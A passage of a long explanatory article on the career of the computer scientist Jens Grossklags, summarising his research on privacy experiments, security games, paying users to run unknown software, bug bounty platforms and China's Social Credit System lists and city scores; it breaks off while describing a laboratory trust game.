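# Jens Grossklags: career and research on security economics, privacy and the governance of AI

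## First privacy experiments and the Berkeley doctorate, 2000–2009

Jens Grossklags is a computer and information scientist who studies why people and organisations protect, or fail to protect, their data and computer systems. He first researched privacy at Humboldt University Berlin and received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2009. He then worked at Princeton as a postdoctoral researcher and lecturer, and at Pennsylvania State University, where he led a laboratory on the economics of security and privacy. He has directed the Chair of Cyber Trust at the Technical University of Munich since January 2017, according to the university's *Prof. Jens Grossklags, Ph.D*.

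Much of Grossklags's work is in security economics, the study of how costs, incentives and information shape decisions about computer security. In *Economics and Security Resource Page*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson attributes many security failures to perverse incentives rather than a lack of suitable technology. For example, banks suffered less cash machine fraud in countries where customers had strong rights, because banks that could not dismiss complaints took more care.

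The central concept is the externality, an effect of a decision on others for which the decision-maker is neither charged nor rewarded. The owner of an infected home computer may notice nothing while it sends spam to thousands of strangers. Cleaning it would take the owner time and money but benefit the strangers, so it stays infected. Companies also have an incentive to disregard harm to others. Moore and Anderson (2011) point to banks that steer customers online to save on branches, even though customers bear part of the resulting fraud.

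The field was very new when Grossklags entered it. In *The State of Economics of Information Security*, Jean Camp dates its beginnings to uncoordinated work at four institutions around 2000 and 2001. Anderson and the economist Hal Varian convened its first workshop at Berkeley in 2002.

### The Berlin shopping experiment

In 2001 both American self-regulation and European data protection law rested on the assumption that people who say they care about privacy will act on it. The evidence came from surveys, which asked only about attitudes. Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt (2001) ran an experiment at Humboldt University Berlin in December 2000 to observe what people did, and reported it in *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*. All three listed the university as their address, Grossklags at its Institute of Information Systems.

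They built an online shop with more than 50 compact cameras and 100 winter jackets and recruited 206 volunteers, 95% of them students, to shop in a university computer laboratory with their own money. They offered a 60% discount, but because of the limited budget, a lottery gave only one participant in ten the right to buy at that price. Each participant filled in a questionnaire about privacy and then signed one of two privacy statements. Under the mild version, the data would go to a reputable European company, and the statement listed the participant's rights under EU law. Under the harsh version, the data would go to an anonymous entity, and the experimenters said they did not know what it would do with them.

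Inside the shop, an animated sales assistant named Luci offered to recommend products based on shoppers' answers to up to 56 multiple-choice questions. The team had deliberately written more questions, and more personal ones, than they expected customers to answer. Some were about the camera's zoom, and others were about how photogenic or conceited shoppers thought they were. Shoppers could skip any question with a "no answer" button. Luci's opening page also invited them to leave their home address. It gave no reason for the request, but shoppers could click a button to continue without doing so.

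The researchers dropped six participants with missing data and 29 who had apparently not seen several of the questions, leaving 171. From the questionnaires they identified four groups: people with marginal concerns, people who disliked being profiled, people who worried about revealing their identity, and "privacy fundamentalists" who worried about everything. The last column of the table uses an index of disclosure. A person's index was higher if they answered more questions, or questions that a panel of 39 people had found more illegitimate, unimportant and difficult.

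| Group | Participants | Gave home address, mild statement | Gave home address, harsh statement | In the highest of three disclosure bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginally concerned | 42 | 70% | 59% | 100% |
| Profiling averse | 45 | 47% | 27% | 78% |
| Identity concerned | 34 | 7% | 35% | 97% |
| Privacy fundamentalists | 50 | 28% | 24% | 78% |
| All | 171 | 40% | 35% | 87% |

Participants answered about 86% of Luci's questions on average, as did the fundamentalists among them. Only three of the 171 avoided the dialogue. Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for this gap between the concern people state about privacy and the data they give away.

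Participants' answers to Luci's questions are weaker evidence than their disclosure of an address. The questions were part of a service, the panel had found roughly two thirds of the camera questions legitimate, and the experimenters had told participants that the search engine needed truthful answers to work. A high answer rate is less surprising under those conditions, and the log files don't show whether the answers were true. The address served no purpose, yet 13 of the 50 fundamentalists gave it. Among the marginally concerned shoppers, 27 of 42 did, so participants' stated views on privacy partly predicted their behaviour.

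The privacy statement made no measurable difference to the answers. Spiekermann and colleagues suggest that the mention of EU law lulled people into a false sense of security, since 40% gave their address after reading it, compared with 35% after the harsh version. That difference is well within chance, and it was reversed in the identity-concerned group. They acknowledge that their sample came from a university and that the fast connection may have made chatting with Luci more inviting than over a modem at home. They advised building protection that does not depend on constant vigilance, for instance by letting shops personalise their offers to a pseudonym that they cannot link to a name.

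### Berkeley and the work with Acquisti

Grossklags moved to California soon afterwards. He held a scholarship from the German National Merit Foundation from 1999 to 2002, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Prof. Jens Großklags, Ph.D*, and by May 2003 his papers gave Berkeley as his affiliation. He took two master's degrees there, one in computer science and one in information management and systems, before completing his dissertation at the School of Information in 2009. John Chuang of that school chaired the committee. The other members were Teck-Hua Ho, a behavioural economist; Deirdre Mulligan, a scholar of technology law; and Varian, co-founder of the workshop.

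His main collaborator on privacy was Alessandro Acquisti, who was also at Berkeley in 2003 and soon moved to Carnegie Mellon University. *Losses, Gains, and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Acquisti and Grossklags, 2003) started from the mismatch that the Berlin experiment had measured. Most people say in surveys that they are willing to act to protect their personal information, but very few do so in experiments, even when it costs little. Economic studies of privacy had generally treated people as rational agents who could manage their own privacy. *Privacy and Rationality in Individual Decision Making* (Acquisti and Grossklags, 2005) gave two reasons to doubt this assumption. Consumers often lack the information they need to decide; a shopper who types in an address cannot know who will buy it later or what the buyer will combine it with. Even with enough information, consumers are likely to trade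 long-term privacy for a short-term benefit.

Hyperbolic discounting describes that trade precisely. Standard economic theory assumes that a person discounts a future cost by the same percentage for each year of delay, so the ranking of two outcomes never changes as they draw nearer. Under hyperbolic discounting, the yearly percentage is high at first and falls as the delay grows. In a common formula, an amount A delayed by D years has a present value of A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience.

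Suppose k is 2, and a shop offers a rebate worth 5 for data whose misuse will do the customer harm worth 10 a year later. At the till the rebate counts as 5 and the harm as 10/3, or about 3.3, so the customer accepts. Asked a year in advance, the same customer values the rebate at 5/3, about 1.7, and the harm, now two years off, at 10/5, or 2, and so refuses. People answer surveys at a similar distance from a purchase but disclose their data at the till, so the stated concern and the disclosure can both be sincere. The Berlin data cannot show whether this happened, because a shopper unaware that any harm might follow would have behaved the same way.

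In *When 25 Cents is too much*, Grossklags and Acquisti (2007) compared what people would accept for selling personal information with what they would pay to protect it. The two-part experiment began with closed yes-or-no questions. They put the selling price of information about a participant's weight at $31.80. As the title indicates, even 25 cents could be too much to pay for protection. According to Anderson, people usually demand dramatically more to sell their information than they will pay to protect it.

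The dollar figure deserves little trust. In 2005 Bernardo Huberman and colleagues found an average of $74.06 for the same item. Experiments that Camp reviews suggest that such prices vary partly because people far from the group's average weight, age or salary ask for more. The gap between selling and protecting is better supported. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein found it again in a field experiment, and also found that the order of the options mattered. If the price depends on whether people are asked to sell or to protect their information, no single number is the value of privacy, and a shopper's behaviour is no purer a measure of it than a questionnaire.

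In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone (2026) objects to treating people's privacy choices as personal inconsistency. He argues that people decide under structural uncertainty, because nobody can know at the moment of disclosure which risks will emerge later. His explanation relies mainly on missing information, which is one half of the 2005 argument. The choice between the explanations matters for policy. If impatience is the problem, better defaults or a pause before disclosure might help. Cofone wants laws that reflect the uncertainty, including a right to be forgotten that lets people revisit a disclosure once its risks become apparent.

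Grossklags also studied the notices that people click through when they install software, working with Nathaniel Good, Mulligan, Joseph Konstan and, on some papers, others. A 2006 article is about how users come to consent to installing spyware and then regret it. *Noticing Notice* (2007) reports a large-scale experiment on when a licence agreement should appear.

### Secure or insure?

On a computer network, one user's risk depends on what all the others do. Grossklags, Chuang and Nicolas Christin of Carnegie Mellon modelled this dependence in *Secure or Insure?* (2008) as a security game, a mathematical model in which each player chooses how much to spend on protection and insurance while the risk depends on everyone's choices. Protection, such as a firewall, makes a loss less likely. Insurance in this model means self-insurance, such as a backup, which makes the loss smaller. Earlier models,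 including one by Varian on which the paper builds, had treated the two as a single security budget.

Each player's expected payoff is

U = M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs

M is the money the player starts with. An attack arrives with probability p, and a successful attack costs the player L, so pL is the expected loss of a player with no defence. The player picks a protection level e and an insurance level s, each between 0 and 1. Full protection costs b and full insurance costs c, with partial amounts in proportion. H, also between 0 and 1, is the protection the network as a whole achieves. Insurance helps only the player who buys it, through the factor (1 − s), while protection works through H, which depends on all the players.

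The rule for H describes the kind of attack:

- H is the average of all players' protection levels when an attacker must work through many machines, for example to slow down a file transfer that they share.
- H is the minimum when one weak password lets an intruder into a whole company. Economists call this the weakest-link game.
- H is the maximum when a single survivor is enough, as with a banned document that stays available while any one computer still serves it.

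In an example with ten players, each faces an expected loss pL of 100, full protection costs 20 and full insurance costs 50. Under the average rule, a player who protects fully raises H by one tenth, which reduces their own expected loss by only 10, so nobody buys protection. Each player then faces the full expected loss of 100, so all ten buy insurance for 50, although they would have paid only 20 each had all of them protected. The other 90 of the benefit from each player's protection would go to the remaining nine, and this is the externality. It grows with the size of the network. Among a hundred players, full protection would reduce its buyer's expected loss by just 1.

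Under the minimum rule, a group can get stuck at a worse outcome because there are several Nash equilibria, situations in which no player gains by changing course alone. In one, all ten protect fully and pay 20 each, since anyone who protects less lowers H for everyone, themselves included. In another, all ten insure and pay 50 each, since protecting one machine stops nothing while the other nine are open. There are also equilibria in between, where all players choose the same protection level e. Each then pays 100 − 80e, which is less than insurance costs if e is above 0.625, or (pL − c)/(pL − b) in general. A group at 0.8 pays 36 each and stays there because nobody can raise the minimum alone.

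Grossklags and colleagues argue that the good outcome is fragile in a large network, because the slightest rumour of one defector leads everyone to switch to insurance. In the example, a fully protected player expects to pay 20 plus 100 times the chance that at least one other player has dropped all protection, so insurance becomes cheaper once that chance passes 30%. With nine other players, this happens if each has a 4% chance of dropping protection, and with 99 others, a chance of about 0.4% each is enough.

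Under the maximum rule, one protected player shields everyone, so a planner would have one of the ten spend 20 and the rest nothing. The paper reports no equilibrium with protection here, because once somebody protects, the others free-ride, and once everybody free-rides, each has a reason to protect. That is true if all players act alike. But an arrangement in which exactly one player protects is stable in the example, because that player would otherwise pay 50 for insurance and the other nine pay nothing. The ten identical players just have no way to settle who pays. The case is also an argument against uniform security policies, since requiring everyone to protect fully would cost 200, when 20 is enough to protect the whole network.

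The paper adds the weakest-target game to the theory. In this game, the attacker always hits the least protected machine and spares the rest, as a spammer might when looking for machines that are easy to hijack. Every player wants to be slightly better defended than the worst, so no set of fixed choices is stable and the players end up randomising. For almost all settings, they put more effort into security than a planner would ask of them, and the extra spending does not always make them more secure. The planner would leave one machine exposed as a decoy, insure it if insurance costs less than the expected loss, and let the others spend almost nothing.

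All of this depends on strong assumptions. The players are identical and indifferent to risk, they choose at the same moment, and they know the rules and calculate perfectly. Costs rise linearly. Attacks occur with a fixed probability, whatever the defences, and there are no fines, liability rules or insurance companies. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang relaxed one assumption almost at once by allowing players to differ in *Security and Insurance Management in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents* (2008). Grossklags and Johnson began to study players with limited information in *Uncertainty in the Weakest-Link Security Game* (2009).

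In *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) tested the assumption of perfect calculation in the laboratory. Berkeley students played two two-player games and one three-player game under the minimum rule, in which the weakest player decided the outcome for all. The students sat apart and used two sliders to set protection and insurance through 150 rounds of five seconds each. Attacks occurred in about one round in three. Protection and insurance cost the same, so the two predicted equilibria, one in which everyone protects and one in which everyone insures, had equal payoffs. The students did not know the minimum rule, how many others were playing, or what those others did.

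None of the three games settled into a predicted equilibrium, whereas players in earlier weakest-link experiments, without chance attacks or insurance, had usually found one quickly. Both players in one pair moved to high protection but kept buying a good deal of insurance, although few attacks got through after round 50. In the group of three, two players came close to buying insurance without protection, which was the sensible strategy, and the third never adapted. Some participants moved the two sliders together, as if protection and insurance were the same thing. Seven students are far too few to establish how people behave in general, and the authors call the study a pilot. Because they also withheld the rules, they could not tell whether players calculated poorly or simply didn't understand the game, though most computer users are similarly uninformed.

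## Princeton and Penn State, 2009–2016

Grossklags went from Berkeley to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy as a postdoctoral researcher for the 2009–10 academic year, and he also lectured in computer science at the university. According to *Steve Schultze to Join CITP as Associate Director*, on the center's blog Freedom to Tinker, Grossklags was then studying how institutions and end users make decisions about complex security risks with limited information.

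He was an assistant professor at Pennsylvania State University by April 2011, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *CRCS Seminar* (2011). He most likely joined in 2010, since his year-long Princeton appointment ended that summer. At Penn State he directed the Security, Privacy and Information Economics Laboratory and held the Haile Family Early Career Professorship. A donor endowed the professorship in 2012, according to Penn State's *Susser awarded Haile Family Early Career Professorship at IST*.

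The 2011 seminar was about an experiment by Grossklags and Nigel Barradale of Copenhagen Business School. They assigned 146 people to high-status or low-status roles and measured how much security and privacy the participants then wanted. People in high-status roles wanted more security, for themselves and for society. Low status only weakly increased the demand for privacy. Grossklags and Barradale concluded that political elites will tend to spend more on security than the population wants, though this extrapolates far beyond roles played in an experiment.

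### One expert among short-sighted players

In the basic security game from Berkeley, all players stood to lose the same amount and calculated perfectly. *When information improves information security*, by Grossklags, Johnson and Christin, puts a single expert among short-sighted players. The expert understands that the risk depends on everybody's choices, while the short-sighted players consider only their own potential loss and the price of protection. Players also differ in what they stand to lose, so the expert may gain from knowing the others' risks before choosing.

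In the weakest-link game, for example, one unprotected machine exposes everyone. The expert has an expected loss of 100, protection costs 20 and insurance costs 50. The other players' expected losses are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so each has a four-in-five chance of having an expected loss above 20 and buying protection.

With two short-sighted players, the chance that both protect is 64%. An expert who cannot see their losses buys insurance for 50, because protection would cost 20 and leave an expected loss of 36. An expert who can see them protects when both of the others do and insures when they don't, at an average cost of 30.8, so the information is worth 19.2. It is worth less in a larger network, because someone is more likely to be unprotected. With nine short-sighted players, all of them protect only about 13% of the time, and the information is worth about 4.

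The example depends on the others following a simple rule that the expert knows. Some students in the Berkeley pilot experiment behaved like neither type of player.

### Paying users to ignore security advice

In *It's All About The Benjamins* (2011), Nicolas Christin, Serge Egelman, Timothy Vidas and Grossklags tested how much money it takes to get people to ignore the common security advice against running programs from unknown sources.

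In September 2010 they posted a job on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for a few cents. They asked workers to download a program and run it for an hour, without telling them what it did. The program ran a timer and sent back data about the computer, including a list of the programs running on it. Participants had to accept a consent form that mentioned a research study, but the university project it named was fictitious and the download came from a privately registered web address, so a criminal could have posted the same job.

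The researchers raised the payment every week for five weeks and allowed each person to take part only once. The last column of the table refers to those who ran the program.

| Payment | Viewed the task | Downloaded the program | Ran it | Share of viewers who ran it | Kept it running for the full hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 141 | 64 | 22% | 59% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 135 | 60 | 22% | 63% |
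| $0.10 | 363 | 190 | 73 | 20% | 67% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 510 | 294 | 36% | 81% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 738 | 474 | 43% | 82% |

Raising the payment from one cent to ten cents did not change the share of participants who ran the program. The share rose sharply at 50 cents, and the higher payments attracted people who were more cautious. About 70% of the participants paid 50 cents or a dollar had an up-to-date version of Windows, compared with 54% of those paid less. The better-paid participants also rated programs from Mechanical Turk as more dangerous, at 2.9 on a five-point scale compared with 2.4. Half of the downloads were of a version that asked for administrator rights, which triggers a warning on newer versions of Windows, but the warning had no measurable effect.

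At least 16% of the 965 computers that ran the program were already infected with malicious software. Computers with security software were infected more often than those without it (17.6% versus 11.6%). Christin and colleagues suggest that security software makes people careless, much as the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safer cars lead people to drive faster. But people also have a reason to install security software after an infection, and the researchers concede that some of the programs they counted as security software were probably malware in disguise.

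Because the payment rose each week, it is hard to separate the effect of money from the effect of time. Workers on discussion forums rated the job as legitimate because the team paid promptly, so trust may have grown along with the payment. The one-cent result avoids this problem because it came from the first week, but its 22% figure describes people already looking for work that pays cents, not internet users in general.

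Symantec, a security company, had reported that criminals advertised hijacked computers for as little as three or four cents each. If users hand over access for a similar sum, an attacker can buy it directly from them. The user loses little, and most of the harm falls on strangers, which is the externality behind the security games.

### Friends' data

Users can also give away other people's data. An app that asks for a friend list may collect the birthdays and photos of hundreds of people who never installed it and can do little to stop it. Grossklags and Yu Pu of Penn State studied this situation, known as interdependent privacy, in a series of papers from 2014 onwards. They first modelled how apps spread through a network when each adoption affects other people's privacy, and later studied how much users care about that effect.

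They used conjoint analysis, a survey method for inferring what people value from their choices between products, to put a price on friends' data. Participants compared versions of a social app that differed in several features, including the data the app collected about them and about their friends. If collecting friends' profiles deterred people as much as a $2 price increase, they would value those profiles at $2. Participants therefore didn't have to name a figure themselves, which most people would find difficult.

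Pu presented the results in January 2017 at PrivacyCon, a research conference of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to the FTC's *PrivacyCon 2017 Segment 3 Transcript* (2017), participants valued their own full profile at about $2.50 and a single friend's at as little as $0.07. They valued friends' data less when they could share it anonymously or when the app needed it to work. Participants who knew more about privacy, or who cared more about others in general, valued friends' data more.

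*You Don't Care About Your Friends' Data* (2017), on the website Consumerist, concluded from the talk that people are "kind of selfish" about privacy, but the prices don't establish that. Pu and Grossklags calculated the price for one friend by dividing the value of all friends' data by about 300, the average number of friends. Someone who thinks of "my friends' data" as a single item may give the same answer for 30 friends as for 300, and the price per friend would then differ tenfold with no difference in concern.

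The total value people place on their friends' data is also uncertain. At $0.07 each, 300 friends' profiles would be worth $21, more than eight times what participants put on their own. But in the same talk, Grossklags said that people often valued a friend's data at a fraction of a cent, which would put all 300 below $3, about the same as their own or less.

Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the dollar amounts, because any distortion in the method should affect all groups similarly. The finding that anonymity makes people less careful with their friends' data therefore deserves more weight than the seven-cent figure. The survey cannot show what people would do with a real app and real friends, and Grossklags's earlier work with Acquisti had found that the price people put on personal data depends heavily on how they are asked. The survey also didn't measure how much the disclosure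 harms the friends.

Grossklags later studied the problem in genetic data, where one person's test reveals something about their relatives. He did this work with Jake Weidman and William Aurite (2019), and studied the same problem in smartphone permissions with Maximilian Marsch and Sameer Patil (2021).

### Bug bounties

Bug bounty programmes pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. Netscape started the first in 1995. By the 2010s, companies were running them through online platforms, and Grossklags studied two of these platforms with Mingyi Zhao and Peng Liu, also of Penn State. Penn State described their 2015 paper, *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems*, as the first empirical study of two major bug bounty platforms.

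Organisations use HackerOne, a US company, to invite hackers to examine their systems. On Wooyun, a Chinese platform, hackers could report a flaw in any website, whether or not its owner had agreed to take part, and Wooyun published the technical details after 45 days. As a result, the reports on Wooyun covered banks, schools and government bodies as well as IT companies, while HackerOne's roughly 100 public programmes all came from IT companies.

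Grossklags presented the findings at the first PrivacyCon, and the FTC's *PrivacyCon Segment 4 Transcript* (2016) records them. Wooyun classed 44% of its reports as high severity, but organisations left about a quarter of all reports there entirely unhandled, and smaller websites had the most trouble. On HackerOne, companies typically first responded within four and a half hours and dealt with most reports within 30 days.

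On HackerOne, money had a limited effect on how many reports hackers submitted. A bounty $100 higher was associated with about three more reports, after allowing for a programme's popularity and how active hackers were on the platform. A third of the programmes paid nothing and still received 20% of the contributions. These figures are correlations, and companies that pay more may differ in other ways, such as by offering more complicated services with more flaws to find.

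The researchers also looked at whether the websites became safer. Among programmes with at least 50 reports over at least four months, the number of reports fell over time for most on HackerOne and rose for most on Wooyun. Grossklags took the decline as a sign of better security, since hackers were finding less despite being paid. He took the rise as a sign that the organisations on Wooyun were poorly prepared.

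A decline could also mean that hackers had moved on. Grossklags and three co-authors later examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that, with each flaw discovered, the chance of finding another fell faster than the reward rose. A hacker is therefore better off switching to a new programme, even if the old one still has serious flaws.

Bounties also attract invalid reports. Suppose a hunter suspects a flaw and has a one-in-five chance of being right. The bounty is $500, and checking the suspicion costs the hunter $50 or the company $100. The hunter can expect to make $100 by submitting it unchecked, but only $50 by checking first, after the cost of the check. So the hunter submits it unchecked, and the company spends $100 examining each report, although four in five are invalid. If the hunter checked first and the company examined only the real flaws, the two would together spend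 an average of $70 per suspicion.

A platform could shift the cost of invalid reports to hunters by charging for them. In this example, any charge above $62.50 makes it worthwhile for the hunter to check a report before submitting it. But the same charge would deter a hunter with a one-in-twenty chance of being right, who would lose money with or without checking, even if the flaw could cost the company many thousands of dollars. Limiting how many invalid reports a hunter may submit has a similar drawback, so a platform has to weigh the cost of invalid reports against the flaws that go unreported.

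Grossklags and Zhao modelled these incentives with the computer scientist Aron Laszka in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (2016), and the three published an article on policy in 2017. With Akash Malbari, they studied the rules that companies set for hunters in *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (2018).

By then the number of reports was clearly a poor measure of what a company gets for its money. An outside report is most valuable when it reveals a flaw that an attacker would have found and the company's own staff would not have found soon. Grossklags, Laszka and three co-authors examined this with data on the Chromium browser in a 2021 workshop paper, and on both Chromium and Firefox in a 2023 study. They found that outside hunters, internal security teams and attackers tended to find different types of flaw. Hunters therefore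 add to what a company's staff can do, but they tend to miss what attackers find, so the team recommended stronger incentives for hunters to look for the types of flaw that attackers are likely to exploit.

How hunters respond to such incentives depends on what they want from the work. A third of HackerOne's programmes had paid nothing, which showed that hunters don't work only for money. Akgul, Laszka, Grossklags and five colleagues examined hunters' own views in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023). According to the Technical University of Munich, the paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at USENIX Security, a leading conference in the field.

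### Policy work in the United States

In 2008, before he joined Penn State, Grossklags and four co-authors, including Deirdre Mulligan of his dissertation committee, published an article on the FTC's role in consumer privacy over the coming decade. The Technical University of Munich lists his testimony and other policy work for the FTC, the National Science Foundation, the White House science office and the defence research agency DARPA.

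The FTC held PrivacyCon in January 2016 to bring researchers together with companies, consumer advocates and regulators. There, Grossklags used the comparison of Wooyun and HackerOne to ask whether it is reasonable to force companies into a system they are not prepared for. He thought it was still unclear which model was better. Wooyun's had brought in more hackers and organisations, but many of those organisations could not handle the reports. His initial assessment of bounty programmes as a whole was positive.

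When he returned on 12 January 2017 to speak with Pu, the FTC already listed him under the Technical University of Munich. He asked how far the sharing of friends' data should be limited, and whether social networks and app developers would be willing to regulate themselves. He said education could help but was only one of several factors, and he saw more promise in transparency. Users had valued apps less when they requested unnecessary data, and had been more careless with their friends' data when nobody could tell who had shared it. He therefore suggested that showing when an app requests unnecessary data, and who shared a friend's data, might change what people agree to.

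## The Chair of Cyber Trust in Munich since 2017

Grossklags's chair belongs to the Department of Computer Science in the School of Computation, Information and Technology at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). TUM's newest pages, which list courses for the summer of 2026, call it the Professorship of Cyber Trust and name him as its professor. His TUM profile on the chair's website describes his post as an Associate Professorship, as does his page at bidt, the Bavarian research institute that funded some of his work. TUM's directory of professors lists him as Professor of Cyber Trust (W3). Both descriptions can apply to the same post, because W3 is the highest pay grade for German professors, while "associate" is an academic rank.

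The chair's website lists nine members besides Grossklags: Mo Chen, Severin Engelmann, Felix Fischer, Michel Hohendanner, Tina Kuo, Carmen Loefflad, Tibor Pósa, Emmanuel Syrmoudis and Chiara Ullstein. Benjamin Johnson, Grossklags's co-author since 2009, is among the alumni. The site lists two research areas, "Usable Security & Privacy" and "Reasonable AI Inferences". The second includes the group's studies of what software should conclude from a person's face. Grossklags is also department editor for sociotechnical security and privacy at *IEEE Security & Privacy*, the magazine that published his 2005 article with Acquisti.

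Since 2019 the group has published more than a dozen papers on China's Social Credit System, a set of government programmes that record, publish, reward and punish the conduct of people and companies. The Chinese government announced its plan for the system in 2014, after years of food scandals, fraud and unpaid debts. It also hoped to give the many citizens without a financial history access to credit.

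The name covers several different systems. Companies run apps such as Sesame Credit, which score consumers who sign up. Some cities score their residents. Government agencies also publish blacklists of people and companies that have broken rules and redlists of those they consider exemplary, and nobody can opt out of these lists. Some Western media described all of this as a single AI-generated score for every citizen.

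### Punishment and praise in Beijing

*Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards* (Engelmann, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined whether people could learn from official websites which conduct would be punished or rewarded. The team downloaded 194,829 records from three registers of misconduct on Beijing's social credit website. The registers covered companies that had not paid their debts, companies that had given the authorities false information, and people and companies with administrative penalties, mostly for traffic offences. The team also collected entries from the redlist, which contained about 1.2 million.

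Every debtor's entry gave a reason for the listing and referred to the law, but none of the redlist entries the team collected gave a reason. For example, the site listed 1,557 "Taxi Stars" without explaining how drivers earned the title. It also named 603 "Five-Star Volunteers" and showed their hours. Readers could guess the threshold from the lowest total, 1,500 hours, but the site did not state it.

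The researchers then studied news stories about real people on the national platform, Credit China, 156 about good conduct and 789 about bad. They sorted the stories by topic with a statistical model and read 46 closely. The negative stories were about the "Lao Lai", people or companies that refuse to repay what they owe. In one, a court had phone companies expose debtors through text messages and the tone that callers hear. The positive stories were about people who put the common good before their own interest, such as those who returned lost property and refused the reward. More than 40% of the negative stories described a debtor who gave in when threatened with the blacklist, but nobody in the positive stories mentioned the redlist as a motive.

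Engelmann and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference, two of which imply that officials left the rewards vague on purpose. A government can exclude any number of people from benefits but has a limited number to give, so exact instructions for earning them could attract more people than it can reward. Vague rewards might also protect the moral appeal of good conduct, because experiments suggest that people who are paid to do the right thing come to treat it as a transaction.

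The third, more mundane explanation is that officials may have filled the blacklists from existing legal records, which already contained reasons. The dates support this, since 95.6% of the debtor entries that the team collected had appeared on a single day in June 2018, which looks like a bulk transfer from another database. This explanation doesn't account for the lack of reasons on the redlist, but an honorary title may never have had a legal justification to copy.

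### Blacklists and redlists across China

Beijing might have been unusual, so for *Blacklists and Redlists in the Chinese Social Credit System* (2021), Engelmann, Chen and colleagues looked at the websites of all 31 provincial-level divisions on the national platform. Access from abroad was unstable, and even through servers in China the work took six months, from June to December 2019. Chongqing's website never responded. They counted 273 blacklists and 154 redlists on the other 30.

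The provinces had set up their lists very differently. Shanxi ran 35 blacklists, while Inner Mongolia and four other divisions each had one blacklist and one redlist. The only list all 30 had was the blacklist of "Lao Lai", here meaning people and companies that had failed to obey a court order. Most other blacklists also dealt with breaches of law or industry rules, such as failing to pay taxes or migrant workers' wages. The most common redlist, in 18 divisions, named companies that had paid their taxes properly. A few redlists rewarded political or moral conduct, including one called "Tianjin Good Man".

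The researchers compared the information in individual records on the "Lao Lai" blacklist with that on the taxpayer redlist. If a division had no taxpayer redlist, they used the only redlist available.

| Information in the record | Blacklist (28 divisions with records) | Redlist (25 divisions with records) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the listing | 24 | 16 |
| Source or responsible authority | 23 | 21 |
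| Date of removal or expiry | 6 | 6 |

Blacklists still gave reasons more often, but nearly two thirds of the divisions also explained their redlist entries. Beijing's practice of giving no reasons for redlist entries was therefore not national, which makes a deliberate policy of vague rewards less likely. The comparison is rough because the team could use only the records available on each website, which numbered in the thousands in some places and fewer than a hundred in others.

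Engelmann and colleagues found no social credit scores on the provincial websites, no ranking of people and no sign that AI was classifying them. The lists were simple public databases, and most required visitors to search for a name. At least ten million citizens were on a blacklist, according to The China Story's *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, and depending on the list they could be barred from planes and high-speed trains or lose subsidies, loans or professional qualifications. According to the same article, the central authorities did not seriously encourage "credit repair", the process for getting off a list, until 2019. Few records gave a removal date, and only eight provincial websites had a standard form for contesting an entry.

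The lists could also change quickly. When the team returned in early 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, 15 of the 25 divisions they could reach had published blacklists related to the virus, and 10 had published redlists. Henan's blacklist included a pharmacy that had raised the price of a pack of masks from 18 to 40 yuan and paid a fine of 80,000 yuan. The redlists praised doctors, nurses, volunteers and donors.

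### City scores

In *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, Chen and Grossklags (2025) identified 56 local systems that score individuals by searching public documents and platforms between February and May 2024. One covers Hainan province and the rest belong to cities, mostly in the richer east. The systems started between 2017 and 2022. Hangzhou's had more than five million registered users. Some cities, such as Hohhot, had not yet published a clear scoring method.

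A typical system gives each adult a starting score and adjusts it according to their conduct. Chen and Grossklags compared four systems in detail. The inputs include financial records and compliance with the law, as well as voluntary work and personal details such as education, profession and marital status. All four systems explained their main categories at least partly, but none published the weights. Residents could therefore learn that volunteering counts, but not whether it could make up for an unpaid fine.

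Cities also score the companies registered there, and some disclose more about how they do it. Legal compliance always has the largest weight, at over 40%, but other weights vary. "Social responsibility" accounts for 185 of 1,000 points in Zhejiang province but 120 in the city of Changde. The score affects how closely officials supervise a company. Changde gives its top-rated companies priority for public funding and bars the lowest-rated from applying for government-funded projects.

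It is less clear how far residents have to take part. Chen and Grossklags use a scale of state intervention devised by the legal scholars Daithí Mac Síthigh and Mathias Siems, which covers factors such as who drafts the rules and whether users can stay out. They rate the personal scores as highly interventionist on the latter factor because the systems target all adults who live and work in a city. But *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by MERICS, a German research institute on China, found that pilot projects using points to steer behaviour beyond legal requirements had either ended or become voluntary. Hangzhou's count of "registered users" also suggests that people sign up. A city can design a score for everyone and still apply it only to those who register, so the written rules alone do not show whether residents have to take part.

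Research based on published records generally has this weakness. The records are good evidence of what officials choose to publish, and they were enough to correct the idea of a single national score. But Chen and Grossklags acknowledge that officials may also follow unpublished rules. A blacklist entry also doesn't show whether the person missed a funeral because of a travel ban or barely noticed the ban. The news stories are even weaker evidence of daily life, because their uniform plots suggest that somebody wrote them to promote the system.

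### A scoring system in the laboratory

In *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2024) used their own small scoring system to study how a score changes the way people treat one another, which records also can't show. In August and October 2022, 156 people, most of them students, came to a laboratory at the Technical University of Munich. The analysis covers the 148 who passed an attention check.

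They played in communities of four. In each round, the software paired the members at random and gave each player 10 units of money. The first player in a pair decided how much to send to the second, the software doubled that amount, and the second player decided how much to return. After every round the game had a 95% chance of continuing, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

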